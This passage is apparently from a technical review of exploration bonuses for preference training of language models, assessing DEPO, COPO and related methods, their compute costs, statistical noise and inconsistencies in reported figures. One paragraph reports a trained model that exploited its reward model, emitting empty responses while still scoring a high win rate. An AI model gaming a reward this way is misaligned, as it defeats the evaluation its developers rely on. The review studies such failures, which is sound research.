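COPO's coin-flipping network needs about as little computation as the coverage matrix. Calculating a pseudo-count takes about 0.26 million operations, and training on a response takes about 0.8 million. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, not its square, so the network can use all 4,096 numbers without a projection. Like DEPO, COPO needs the hidden states of a frozen model, which may require an extra pass if the reference model changes between rounds. Bai and colleagues trained COPO on four A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each and say that the network needs little computation, but they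 don't report how long it takes.

COPO's formula also averages over the current policy's responses, which would normally require fresh sampling. Bai and colleagues store the policy's response to each prompt at the start of a round and calculate pseudo-counts for the sampled pairs. This suggests they reuse the stored responses during training, so COPO may avoid the extra sampling too.

An ensemble takes more compute, mainly because it requires a reward model. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the 100 ensemble members added few parameters, but the reward model itself had about 9 billion and had to score all 16 responses to each prompt. At 500 tokens per response, scoring takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per prompt, not counting the reward model's training.

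If the radius were instead used to choose a pair from the 16 responses, the frozen model would have to process 14 more responses per prompt than in DEPO, adding about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. Comparing the 120 possible pairs would then take fewer than 10 million operations, because V⁻¹ has to multiply only the 16 feature vectors, not all 120 differences. As with RepExp, running the language model accounts for almost all the computation.

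Computing the radius at every token takes a lot of computation. Tuyls and colleagues tested a version of RepExp that raises the probability of tokens leading to unfamiliar hidden states. To find those hidden states, the model has to process every candidate token at every step. Even with at most 128 candidates, the method was so slow that they tested it on only 200 MATH questions. It solved more of them than ordinary sampling only with more than about 500 attempts per question.

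### Computing costs and the number of labels

The efficiency of a bonus depends on all the labelling and computing needed to reach a given quality, not just the compute used by the bonus itself. If people label the comparisons at one minute each, 20,000 comparisons take 333 hours. A bonus that reached the same quality with 10 per cent fewer labels would save 33 hours, far more than the time needed to calculate it. Even the 37 per cent overhead that RepExp added to each step could be worthwhile.

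If a model provides the labels, most of the benefit of needing fewer comparisons comes from generating and training on fewer responses. Zhang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so each label takes about as much compute as the reference model's pass over the same pair. PairRM, COPO's labeller, is twenty times smaller.

Methods that choose among many responses save labels by generating more text per label. A method that writes 16 responses and labels one pair generates eight times as much text per label as one that writes two. If it needs a tenth as many labels, it generates 20 per cent less text in total. If it needs half as many, it generates four times as much, which makes sense only if labels are expensive.

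Tuyls and colleagues likewise note that RepExp's selection method needs fewer checks than random picking but doesn't save computing time, because the model first has to generate the whole pool of responses. They give protein design as an example of when the method is worthwhile, since checking a candidate there means laboratory work. From pools of 2,048 generated sequences, random picking needed an average of 240.3 candidates to find a plausible one, and RepExp needed 6.7. They used scores from a program that predicts protein structure in place of laboratory tests.

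Bai and colleagues compared COPO with a simpler way of using more computing time. In each round of online DPO, they paired the current policy with a best-of-five version of itself, which draws five responses to a prompt and returns the highest-ranked one. This raised online DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 33.17 to 34.12 per cent, below COPO's 35.54 per cent. COPO generates only one response per prompt, although differences in training could also have contributed to its higher win rate.

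The COPO experiment with 20 per cent of the data gives a rough idea of how many labels the method might save. After three rounds with about 12,000 comparisons in total, COPO reached a win rate of 31.80 per cent. Online DPO on the full dataset reached 30.89 per cent after one round of about 20,000 comparisons. But COPO had refreshed its responses twice by then, which helps even without a bonus, so the saving can't be credited to the counts alone. DEPO has no comparable measurement. Testing whether its bonus saves labels would require training with and without it on increasing numbers of comparisons and recording how many each version needs to reach the same win rate.

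## What the DEPO experiments show

Zhang and colleagues trained models with DEPO, DPO, XPO and POPO, using the same number of comparisons for each method, and evaluated the results. DEPO scored highest on almost every test, but its lead over POPO, the method most like it, was small except in programming.

### The main comparison

All four methods start from Llama-3-8B-SFT, a model trained on example answers but not on preferences. The prompts come from UltraFeedback. In each of three rounds, the policy generates pairs of responses and an 8-billion-parameter reward model labels them.

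The same reward model also judges the in-domain test, which uses held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and the Alpaca test, which uses the AlpacaEval prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench have other judges. The last four rows of the table give results for academic tests of general knowledge (MMLU), graduate-level science (GPQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

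| After the third round | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain win rate (%) | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Win rate on Alpaca prompts (%) | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 36.14 | 38.23 | 40.13 | 41.56 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.29 | 8.21 | 8.38 | 8.45 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.08 | 63.12 | 63.18 | 63.23 |
| GPQA (%) | 31.24 | 31.01 | 31.94 | 32.50 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 59.61 | 59.34 | 59.07 | 59.82 |
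| GSM8K (%) | 77.38 | 78.41 | 77.63 | 78.39 |

DEPO leads in seven of the eight rows and trails XPO by 0.02 points in the other. The results are not independent, because they all come from the same trained models, and one lucky training run could raise several scores at once.

The in-domain results are consistent with better exploration. DEPO's lead over POPO is 0.1 points after the first round, when the starting model has written all the responses for both methods, and grows to 0.7 after the second and 0.9 after the third. On the Alpaca prompts, the lead grows little, from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.4 again.

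On GPQA, DPO has the largest second-round drop, from 32.84 to 30.76, even though it has no exploration bonus, and XPO doesn't recover in the third round. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless report that every method drops in the second round and recovers in the third, and suggest that exploring uncertain responses lowers scores in the short term. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so DEPO's final lead over POPO amounts to two or three questions.

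### Where the baseline results come from

The baseline results are almost identical to those that Chen and colleagues published for the same three methods. In the first two rounds, all 24 win rates and average rewards on the in-domain and Alpaca prompts match when rounded to the same number of decimals. In the third round, the win rates differ by at most 0.2 points.

New training runs would rarely agree this closely, so Zhang and colleagues probably reused at least some results or trained models from the earlier paper. This is common practice, and they state that all methods share the same base model, labeller and sampler design. But reuse means that DEPO and POPO may differ in more than the radius.

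Several settings seem to differ. In each round, Chen and colleagues continued training from the previous round's model, made that model the new reference, and used only the latest portion of the data. Zhang and colleagues describe restarting from the same base model in every round, and DEPO's objective uses all comparisons collected so far. Chen and colleagues also lowered POPO's bonus weight α from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to zero, so POPO's third round was plain DPO.

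Another difference is β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, while DEPO's default is 0.03. Zhang and colleagues tested three values of β for DEPO, so it is possible to compare the two methods at the same value:

| After the third round | POPO, β = 0.1 | DEPO, β = 0.1 | DEPO, β = 0.03 | DEPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on Alpaca prompts (%) | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
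| Average reward on Alpaca prompts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.63 | 77.28 | 78.39 | 77.80 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.18 | 63.06 | 63.23 | 63.09 |

DEPO leads POPO on all four measures only with β = 0.03. With β = 0.1 it is slightly behind on all four, and with β = 0.01 it is ahead only on GSM8K. Nobody seems to have tried β = 0.03 for POPO in this setting, so tuning β could explain DEPO's whole lead on these tests.

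The β experiment also changes the strength of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues kept α × β constant, so α is ten times as large at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1. Because the gradient of the DPO loss shrinks with β, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bonus ten times as strong relative to the labels. The best result, at β = 0.03, could reflect a better KL penalty, a better bonus weight or chance.

### How large the noise is

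A lead of 0.4 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is about three prompts. At a win rate near 92.6 per cent, the choice of prompts alone gives each result a standard error of about 0.9 points. Testing both models on the same prompts makes the estimate of the difference between them somewhat more precise, but a 0.4-point lead could still easily be due to chance.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has the same prompts. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, a win rate of about 40 per cent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than DEPO's lead of 1.43 points. If the two models' results were independent, the in-domain test would need about 19,000 prompts for the lead of 0.9 points to equal two standard errors.

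Training adds more variation, because the same method produces different models with different random seeds. Error bars that reflect only the choice of test prompts omit this variation. Xie and colleagues put it at 3 to 4 points of win rate. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters with online DPO, using three seeds for each setting. With a strong reward model as labeller and judge on a harmlessness task, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 1.0 to 3.2 points. The figure may differ for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it would have to be much lower for a lead of 0.4 or 0.9 points to stand out.

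The DEPO paper gives a rough measure of this variation because it reports win rates for DEPO's default sampler twice. The main results are 89.5 per cent in the second round and 92.8 in the third. A separate test of samplers, apparently on the Alpaca prompts, gives 88.6 and 92.5. These gaps of 0.9 and 0.3 points, for nominally the same method, are about as large as DEPO's lead over POPO.

Choosing settings on the test prompts can also create a small lead. Suppose three values of β are equally good and training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the three will score about 0.4 points above the true average, which is as large as DEPO's whole lead on the Alpaca prompts. POPO had a similar advantage, since Chen and colleagues chose its α by performance on AlpacaEval. Asghari and colleagues avoided the problem by using 1,000 prompts for tuning and another 1,000 for the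 final evaluation.

None of DEPO's leads over POPO on the chat tests clearly exceeds the noise. DEPO's 5.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 is more convincing, but POPO accounts for 4 of those points, so most of that lead doesn't depend on the radius.

### The bonus scale and the sampler

Zhang and colleagues tested values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 for c_b, which sets the typical size of the uncertainty b. They plotted an "effective comparison ratio" after each round, and 0.02 did best. They conclude that a moderate bonus balances exploration against overly aggressive changes.

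The published formula makes this explanation doubtful. Raising c_b from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the weight of a typical pair's bonus gradient by at most about 1 per cent, and setting c_b to 0.1 changes it by only about 10 per cent compared with no radius. A clear difference between 0.01 and 0.02 would therefore more likely come from random variation, or from code that gives the radius more influence than the formula does.

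The experiment also omits c_b = 0, the most useful value because it would remove the radius and leave everything else unchanged. Without that run, no result in the paper isolates the radius's contribution. The comparison with POPO can't replace that run because the settings seem to differ in many other ways.

In the sampler test, the final win rate was 92.5 per cent when both responses came from the current policy, and 91.7 per cent when one came from the previous policy and the other from the original model. The difference is small, but sampling both responses from the current policy also did better in Chen and colleagues' test with plain DPO.

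The average rewards in this test are harder to trust. For the mixed sampler, Zhang and colleagues list −4.09 and −2.63, which also appear in Chen and colleagues' sampler test. Two different algorithms are unlikely to produce the same pair of rewards to two decimals, so these numbers, unlike the win rates, may have been carried over by mistake.

### Programming problems

DEPO's largest lead is on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, writes two programs for each training problem. The program that passes more test cases wins, and ties go to the one with fewer compilation or runtime errors. The final score is the share of held-out problems the model solves in one attempt.

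| Problems solved (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 65.3 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO's score on easy problems is 65.3 in one version of the preprint and 62.5 in another, so its lead over POPO is either 7.1 or 4.3 points. Both figures are far larger than its lead on any chat test. The labels are also more trustworthy here, because they depend on whether a program passes test cases rather than on a reward model's scores.

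The precision of these scores depends on how many problems were held out. With 100 easy problems, the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, and with 300 it would be about 4. Before training, the model also solved a larger share of the hard problems than of the medium ones, which suggests that the scores may be noisy.

If the lead is real, the radius is unlikely to be the cause, because under the published formula it typically changes the weights of the bonus gradient by at most about 2 per cent. XPO and POPO add a whole bonus term to DPO, yet all three finish within a point of one another, so it would be strange if slightly reweighting that term had several times the effect of adding it. A different β, other training settings or a difference between the code and the formula would be more plausible explanations.

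### An inconsistency in the coverage figures

A direct way to check whether DEPO explores more is to measure how widely its comparisons cover the feature space. The preprint has a table of such measurements based on eigenvalues, each of which gives the amount of coverage along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ten largest eigenvalues make up 59 per cent of the total, the fifty largest make up 72 per cent, and the *effective dimension* is 81 per cent of the full dimension.

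These figures can't all be right. The effective dimension is

(e₁ + e₂ + …)² / (e₁² + e₂² + …)

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the eigenvalues. If all d eigenvalues are equal, the result is d, and if one is much larger than the rest, the result is close to 1. When ten eigenvalues hold 59 per cent of the total, their average share is 0.059. The squared shares of these ten then add up to at least 10 × 0.059² = 0.0348, so the effective dimension is at most 1/0.0348, or about 29. But 81 per cent of DEPO's 512 dimensions would be 415.

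A smaller feature space wouldn't resolve the contradiction. The eleventh to fiftieth eigenvalues hold 13 per cent of the total, an average of 0.325 per cent each. No later eigenvalue can be larger than that average, so the remaining 28 per cent requires at least 87 more. The space must therefore have at least 137 dimensions, and 29 is only 21 per cent of 137.

If the eigenvalue shares are right, responses differ mostly along a few directions and many other directions have little coverage, which would leave plenty to explore. An effective dimension of 81 per cent would instead mean that DEPO had already covered the space quite evenly. The table can't support either conclusion until someone corrects it.

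### What the experiments can show about human labels

The abstract, including the version in *Frontiers of Computer Science*, concludes that DEPO improves sample efficiency, meaning it learns more from each label. The win rates give a rough estimate of how many labels it might save. On the in-domain test, DEPO's win rate rises from 68.9 per cent after the second round to 74.1 after the third. If the rise is steady, it passes POPO's final 73.2 after about 2.83 rounds, which would save about 6 per cent of the labels. The same calculation for the Alpaca prompts gives about 4 per cent. Even if DEPO's leads are real, these savings are far smaller than the tenfold reduction that Asghari and colleagues measured for their full algorithm.

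Using a reward model as the labeller applies the same standard to every pair, costs little, and lets other researchers repeat the experiment. The same reward model can also evaluate the trained model, which Chen and colleagues consider closest to real use.

When the same reward model labels the training data and judges the results, a policy can win by exploiting that model's mistakes. In an extreme example, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with a 7-billion-parameter safety reward model in both roles. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the model's win rate over its starting version was above 70 per cent. DEPO avoided such a collapse, since its GSM8K score rose from 71.77 to 78.39 and it also did well with AlpacaEval's separate judge. Still, a gain of less than a point is weak evidence of better answers when the training labeller is the judge.

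People also disagree with one another and make careless mistakes, and DEPO's radius treats every label as equally informative. A method that selects unfamiliar pairs may give people more comparisons they find hard to judge. An experiment with a reward model can't show whether this would cancel the benefit of choosing unfamiliar pairs.

The three large rounds resemble a real labelling project, in which people receive work in batches. However, the bonus can influence the data only twice, after the first and second rounds of training. In the third round, the bonus can still change the policy, but no new labels follow.

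### Later work

There seems to be no independent replication of DEPO yet, no public code, and no later paper that uses it as a baseline. The journal's page lists no citations. *AERO* (2026) does include COPO as a baseline, though in an adapted form "rather than an exact reproduction". The adapted form drops the UltraFeedback responses that COPO ranked alongside the policy's own and uses only fresh ones. One variant also trains the coin-flipping network on a rolling buffer of recent responses, as in the original counting method.

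Methods that seek informative comparisons may not beat random selection. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with an active method that first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. With the same number of labels, the active method gave no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per update cycle. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate on harmlessness of 85.1 per cent with random pairs and 66.4 per cent with active selection.

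This result doesn't count strongly against the radius. A large gap in implicit reward means the policy already assigns one response a high probability of winning, so the active method may have chosen pairs too lopsided to improve the policy much. But given this result, any method for saving labels should have to beat a baseline of random pairs.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, which studies mathematics problems with checkable answers, includes the kind of control that DEPO lacks. The paper compares several weights for a novelty bonus with no bonus, using three seeds. Adding the bonus lowered average accuracy. However, when the model trained with the bonus was used only to explore, and a separate student model learned from the results, several bonus weights produced a better student than training without a bonus. A preference-based method could use the same separation to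 keep exploration from harming the final policy.

### A test that would isolate the radius

The most important missing run is DEPO with c_b = 0 and every other setting unchanged. With a minus sign in the practical objective, this is POPO's bonus under DEPO's settings. DEPO and this version should use the same seeds and start from the same first-round comparisons, which the bonus can't affect. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so a researcher could add the radius to it and run the comparison without DEPO's own code.

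A third version could shuffle the values of b randomly among the pairs, so that the bonus would have the same typical size but be unrelated to what past comparisons cover. If DEPO beat the version with c_b = 0 but not the shuffled version, the gain would come from adding a small constant to the bonus, and the coverage matrix would be unnecessary.

The programming task is the best place to start because its reported lead is large, at 4.3 points. With four runs of each version, that lead would equal about two standard errors, even if training runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Detecting the in-domain lead of 0.9 points would take about 40 runs of each version, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points.

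The test should also record the radius of every new pair before adding it to the coverage matrix, using the same frozen features for all versions. If DEPO works as intended, its second and third rounds should contain more pairs with a large radius than the same rounds with c_b = 0. This measure would be much more sensitive than the final win rate, because each run provides thousands of pairs. If the radii were the same, the bonus would not be changing which comparisons DEPO collects, and any difference in win rate would need another explanation.

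## Using an existing dataset: seeking or avoiding uncertainty

DEPO collects all its own comparisons, but many projects start with a public dataset or labels from earlier work. Whether these projects should favour uncertain responses depends mainly on whether anyone will label new responses.

### When no new labels will come

In the earlier example with two features, nine past comparisons lie along the first axis and one along the second. Suppose responses A and C were each compared with a response B, where A differs from B by one unit along the first axis and C differs from B by one unit along the second. A won six of its nine comparisons, and C won its only one. A logistic regression with λ = 1 then puts A 0.47 above B and C 0.40 above B. For simplicity, the table uses a confidence width of 1.

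| Response | Estimated gap to B | Radius | Gap plus radius | Gap minus radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.11 | −0.31 |

Adding the radius selects C, and subtracting it selects A.

Trying C does little harm if new labels follow. If C loses its next comparison with B, its estimated gap drops to 0 and its radius to 0.58, so its optimistic score falls below A's and the rule selects A again. Without new labels, the policy would keep answering with C because of a single label. If C is really 1 worse than B, that label still had a 27 per cent chance of favouring it. Pessimism has a drawback too, since avoiding C means never learning whether it was the best response.

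Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the pessimistic rule for linear rewards. They score each policy by

θ̂ᵀ(φ̄ − v) − w · √( (φ̄ − v)ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ̄ − v) )

and choose the policy with the highest score. Here θ̂ is the ordinary estimate of the reward weights, φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, w is the confidence width, and v is the feature vector of a baseline. The score is the lowest value, relative to the baseline, that the policy could have under any weights within the confidence bound.

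The baseline v is necessary because comparisons only measure differences in reward. Without it, A's norm in the one-hot example stayed large however often annotators compared A with B. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. The choice can change which option the rule selects, because v cancels when estimated rewards are compared but not in the penalty. With a width of 2, A's score in the table falls to −0.17 and the rule selects B, but it would select A if A were the baseline. When the uncertainty is large, the pessimistic rule therefore selects the baseline.

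Zhu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall is at most a constant times w times the radius of the best policy's average features, relative to v. The data therefore need to cover the best policy's responses, but not those of every other policy. They also construct a problem with four responses in which the ordinary estimate leads to an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The table suggests how more data can fail to help, since the estimate for C would still rest on one label if every further comparison were between A and B.

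They simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times, and the results matched the theory. For neural networks, whose confidence sets are hard to compute, they regard a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model as an approximation to pessimism. The KL penalty is one such penalty, but it hardly penalises untested responses that the starting model often gives.

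### Pessimism within DPO

VPO avoids computing a confidence set. Online, its bonus favours rewards under which a policy could do well, and on a fixed dataset the same term enters with the opposite sign:

−L_DPO(π) + αβ · E_cal[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Maximising this raises the probability of the calibration responses. In the earlier prompt where nobody had judged C, the reversed sign penalises the policy that mostly answers with C, so VPO chooses the policy that mostly answers with A.

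Cen, Mei and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward. That reward is the function that minimizes the policy's expected reward plus a penalty for fitting the labels badly. A small α makes the penalty large and keeps the reward close to the ordinary estimate.

Their bound on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, but only if the data cover both the trained policy and the best one. The bound includes the squared radius between the trained policy's average features and those of the calibration distribution. In a direction without data, this term can grow in proportion to N, and the bound then grows with more data. The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues has no such term.

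The main experiment uses ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Cen, Mei and colleagues paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and trained three language models on the pairs. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 iterations and kept getting worse, while VPO's held steady. This is useful evidence that VPO resists overtraining, but weaker evidence about how it handles untested responses, because the training pairs include every answer option. Stopping DPO earlier might have avoided much of the decline.

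Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference, apply a penalty after training. They lower each response's estimated reward by its uncertainty, which changes the trained policy to

π_robust(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( −penalty(y)/β )

The scale of the penalty matters a great deal. With β = 0.1, penalizing one response by 0.5 more than another divides its probability relative to the other by about 150.

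The penalty is computed from a graph in which responses are points and comparisons are links. The graph's matrix, the *Laplacian*, is the coverage matrix for one-hot features without the λI term. It has no ordinary inverse, so the formula uses a pseudo-inverse, which is zero in directions without data. As a result, the penalty can wrongly be lowest for responses that nobody has compared. If annotators have compared only A with B, then A and B get a positive penalty and C gets a penalty of zero.

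The theorem excludes this case by requiring a chain of comparisons between any two responses, a condition that language datasets almost never meet. Restoring the λI term would fix the problem. With λ = 1 and 100 comparisons of A with B, the uncertainty would be 1 for C and 0.71 for each of A and B.

In a small grid world where a few actions had most of the comparisons, the method had a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and 73 per cent fewer constraint violations. The language model test is much weaker. Ahmed and colleagues replaced the graph penalty with an ambiguity score based on the gap in log-probability between the two responses. Preference accuracy stayed at 0.58, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.67, and the average gap in log-probability rose from 21.97 to at most 23.05. If both responses in a pair have the same ambiguity score, the score cancels when the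 probabilities are normalised, so the test doesn't show that the graph penalty works for language models.

### An "exploratory" method that reweights fixed data

*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces UE-DPO, a method for training models that answer questions about images. Despite its name, UE-DPO does not explore, because it samples no new responses and requests no new labels. The uncertainty it uses comes from the model being trained rather than from past comparisons.

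For each token in a stored response, UE-DPO finds the token that the model would predict from a blurred copy of the image. If the model still assigns this token a higher probability than the stored one when given the clear image, it is probably relying on language patterns rather than the image. In preferred responses, UE-DPO then gives up to 30 per cent more gradient weight to some uncertain tokens that depend little on the image. In rejected responses, it gives up to 30 per cent less weight to some uncertain tokens that depend heavily on the image, so that training doesn't erase correct details.

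The reweighting seems to help on small datasets. With 5,700 comparisons, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark fell to 17.4 per cent, against 22.9 with DPO. With 16,000 comparisons, the rates were 12.5 and 13.4. On a smaller Qwen model, UE-DPO also reduced hallucinations, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 90.0 before training to 85.1. The paper suggests that the model became more cautious and answered "yes" less often. These gains are evidence that the method makes better use of existing labels, but they don't show whether exploration works.

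### Starting from old comparisons

If new labels will follow, an existing dataset can make exploration more efficient. DEPO as published starts with V = λI, which treats all directions as untested. A *warm start* would fill the matrix first:

V = λI + c · Σ ψψᵀ

The sum runs over the old comparisons, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. The frozen feature model has to process each old response once, in a pass that DPO needs anyway.

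Suppose 60,000 old comparisons, each with a ψ of length 1, cover 512 features evenly, and λ = c = 1. A new pair of the same length has a radius of about 0.09 in a covered direction, compared with 1 in a direction that the old data missed. With a cold start, both pairs have a radius of 1, and new labels are needed to recover the difference. A warm start also lets the bonus act before the first new batch, so in a three-round run like DEPO's, it could influence all three batches instead of two.

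The policy should also train on the old labels. If only V includes them, the radius is small for questions that the labels answer but the policy hasn't learned.

Giving an old dataset full weight (c = 1) often overstates how much information it contains. The dataset may pair a strong model's responses with a weak model's, and such lopsided comparisons contain little information. Other datasets rank several responses to a prompt. A ranking of four equally good responses yields six pairs, but under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model it contains only 64 per cent of the information in six separate comparisons.

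Differences between old and new raters limit how useful the old data can be, no matter how much of it there is. Suppose the old raters share a reward weight along one axis, and that weight typically differs from the new raters' weight by 0.2. Then 10,000 evenly matched comparisons along that axis, each with a one-unit difference, are worth only about 99 comparisons by the new raters. A suitable c for this axis would be about 0.01. Without it, the radius would fall to 0.01, and the bonus would steer the policy away from comparisons that could reveal the disagreement.

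Old and new responses may also have no comparisons between them, like the two separately compared pairs in the earlier example. If A and B come from the old dataset and C and D from the new policy, more comparisons within each pair hardly reduce the radius of 1.00 between A and C. A single comparison of A with C lowers that radius to 0.71 and lowers the radius between B and D almost as much. It therefore helps to have annotators compare some new responses with old ones. Li and Yan's scheme of comparing each policy with its predecessor follows similar logic.

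An online run collects no new labels after its final round of training, so that round in effect uses a fixed dataset. This is a good reason to remove the bonus for that round, as Xie and colleagues did for XPO and Chen and colleagues did for SE-POPO. Subtracting the uncertainty instead would also be consistent with the theory.

### Posterior sampling from old preferences

A Bayesian method can use old comparisons without a separate bonus. It starts with a probability distribution over the reward weights and updates it with the old labels, giving a *posterior*. It then draws one set of weights at random from the posterior and acts as if they were correct. Repeated draws differ mainly where the data leave the weights uncertain, so the method tries different options there.

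Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, use this approach in a method called warmPref-PS. They model past raters as potentially unreliable in two ways: a rater may choose carelessly or may have reward weights that differ from the true ones. Labels from unreliable raters then change the posterior less, much as a small c would reduce their effect on V.

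Exact updates are difficult, so the practical version refits the weights many times. Every fit keeps each old comparison with probability one half and adds noise to the other terms of the loss. The weights from each fit are an approximate sample from the posterior.

In simulations with ten options and 100 rounds, as few as five old comparisons from a mediocre rater reduced regret by 25 to 50 per cent. The method still beat its baselines when given the wrong rater reliability, although by a smaller margin. The online feedback was numerical scores, which are more informative than comparisons. All the data were synthetic, and each result is an average over only five runs.

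PSPL, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, uses comparisons in both phases. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, designed it for problems in which a program takes a sequence of actions and a rater compares two whole sequences. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw two reward functions, and two models of how the environment responds to actions, from the posterior.
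2. Compute the best policy for each draw.
3. Run both policies once and ask a rater to compare the results.
4. Update the posterior with the new label.

The aim is a good final policy, so poor attempts along the way don't count. PSPL's bound on the final policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√K for K online comparisons, and also exponentially with the number of old ones. The exponential factor depends on the raters' error rate but not on how varied the old comparisons are, so it is safer to read the bound as a sign that high-quality old data help than to use it to decide how many labels to collect.

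PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods on two standard control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar. Only one of these methods used old data, so it is the fairer comparison. Agnihotri and colleagues also compared PSPL with that method on image generation, using Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human comparisons, and PSPL's images received higher rewards.

Applying PSPL directly to a language model would mean training two policies for every round of labels. The version of double Thompson sampling that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested is a related method that takes less compute, since it needs no policy training. Researchers could train its reward model on an existing dataset before collecting any new labels.

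### Choosing which existing pairs to label

When responses are plentiful but labels are scarce, a program can use uncertainty to choose which existing pairs to label, without generating new text. Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling the pair with the largest radius, as in the earlier design for new responses. The radius doesn't depend on which response wins, so the program can choose a whole batch before collecting any of its labels, updating V after each choice. In the example with nine comparisons along one axis and one along the other, the next eight labels would all go to the second axis if pairs of equal length were available on both.

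This rule treats all directions as equally important, including those that only distinguish bad responses from worse ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, focus on uncertainty that affects the best policy. Their method works with a fixed collection of action sequences from control tasks. It trains several reward models on the labels so far, then computes a *value function* for each, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation. For value functions i and j, it labels the pair of sequences with the largest value of

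| ( Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁) ) − ( Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂) ) |

where Vᵢ(τ₁) is the value that function i gives to the first sequence. If one function gives the two sequences values of 8 and 3 and another gives them 4 and 6, the result is 7. If the second function gives them 6 and 1, the result is 0, because both functions agree that the gap is 5. Like the radius, the rule measures uncertainty about a gap, so it can also choose lopsided pairs.

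After the last label is collected, OPRIDE trains the final policy pessimistically, using the average of the learned rewards and a lower *discount factor* where the value functions differ most. A reward ten steps ahead keeps 90 per cent of its value with a factor of 0.99, but 3 per cent with 0.7. Since the rewards in this setting are never negative, the lower factor reduces the value of uncertain situations and makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the learned reward.

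Yang and colleagues gave each method ten labels per task. OPRIDE scored highest on eight of ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Its scores across the ten tasks average 67.3 (the paper prints 65.3), compared with 57.0 for the best alternative. On six maze tasks, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and the best alternative averaged 52.8.

Another test suggests that the labels didn't always matter much. On the Meta-World task "push", training with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1, so most of OPRIDE's score came from the existing action sequences. On "sweep", however, the zero reward scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

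The ablation on seven Meta-World tasks gives a clearer idea of which parts of OPRIDE help:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline without OPRIDE's discount or selection rule | 45.8 |
| Discount, random pairs | 58.1 |
| Discount, pairs on which the reward models disagree | 56.8 |
| Discount, OPRIDE's selection rule | 83.5 |

Two of the seven tasks account for about two thirds of the selection rule's lead over random selection. Selecting by disagreement between reward models did no better than random selection.

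In a control task, two reward models can disagree about situations that a good policy never reaches, and using value functions helps to keep those disagreements from affecting which pairs are selected. When a rater judges a language model's complete response to a prompt, there are no later steps, so the value is the reward. OPRIDE's rule then becomes a form of reward-model disagreement, much like the rule that failed to beat random pairs. Its advantage might return in long conversations or in tasks where a model takes many actions. For single responses, the experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues are more relevant evidence that selection can help.

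The discount doesn't carry over directly either. If a 200-token response receives its reward only at the end, a discount factor of 0.99 per token reduces that reward to 13 per cent of its value, which would mainly favour short answers. A developer could instead subtract the ensemble's spread, or a multiple of the radius, from each response's reward before training the final policy. The developer would then be using the same measure of uncertainty to choose which pairs to label and to keep the final policy away from responses that are still poorly tested.
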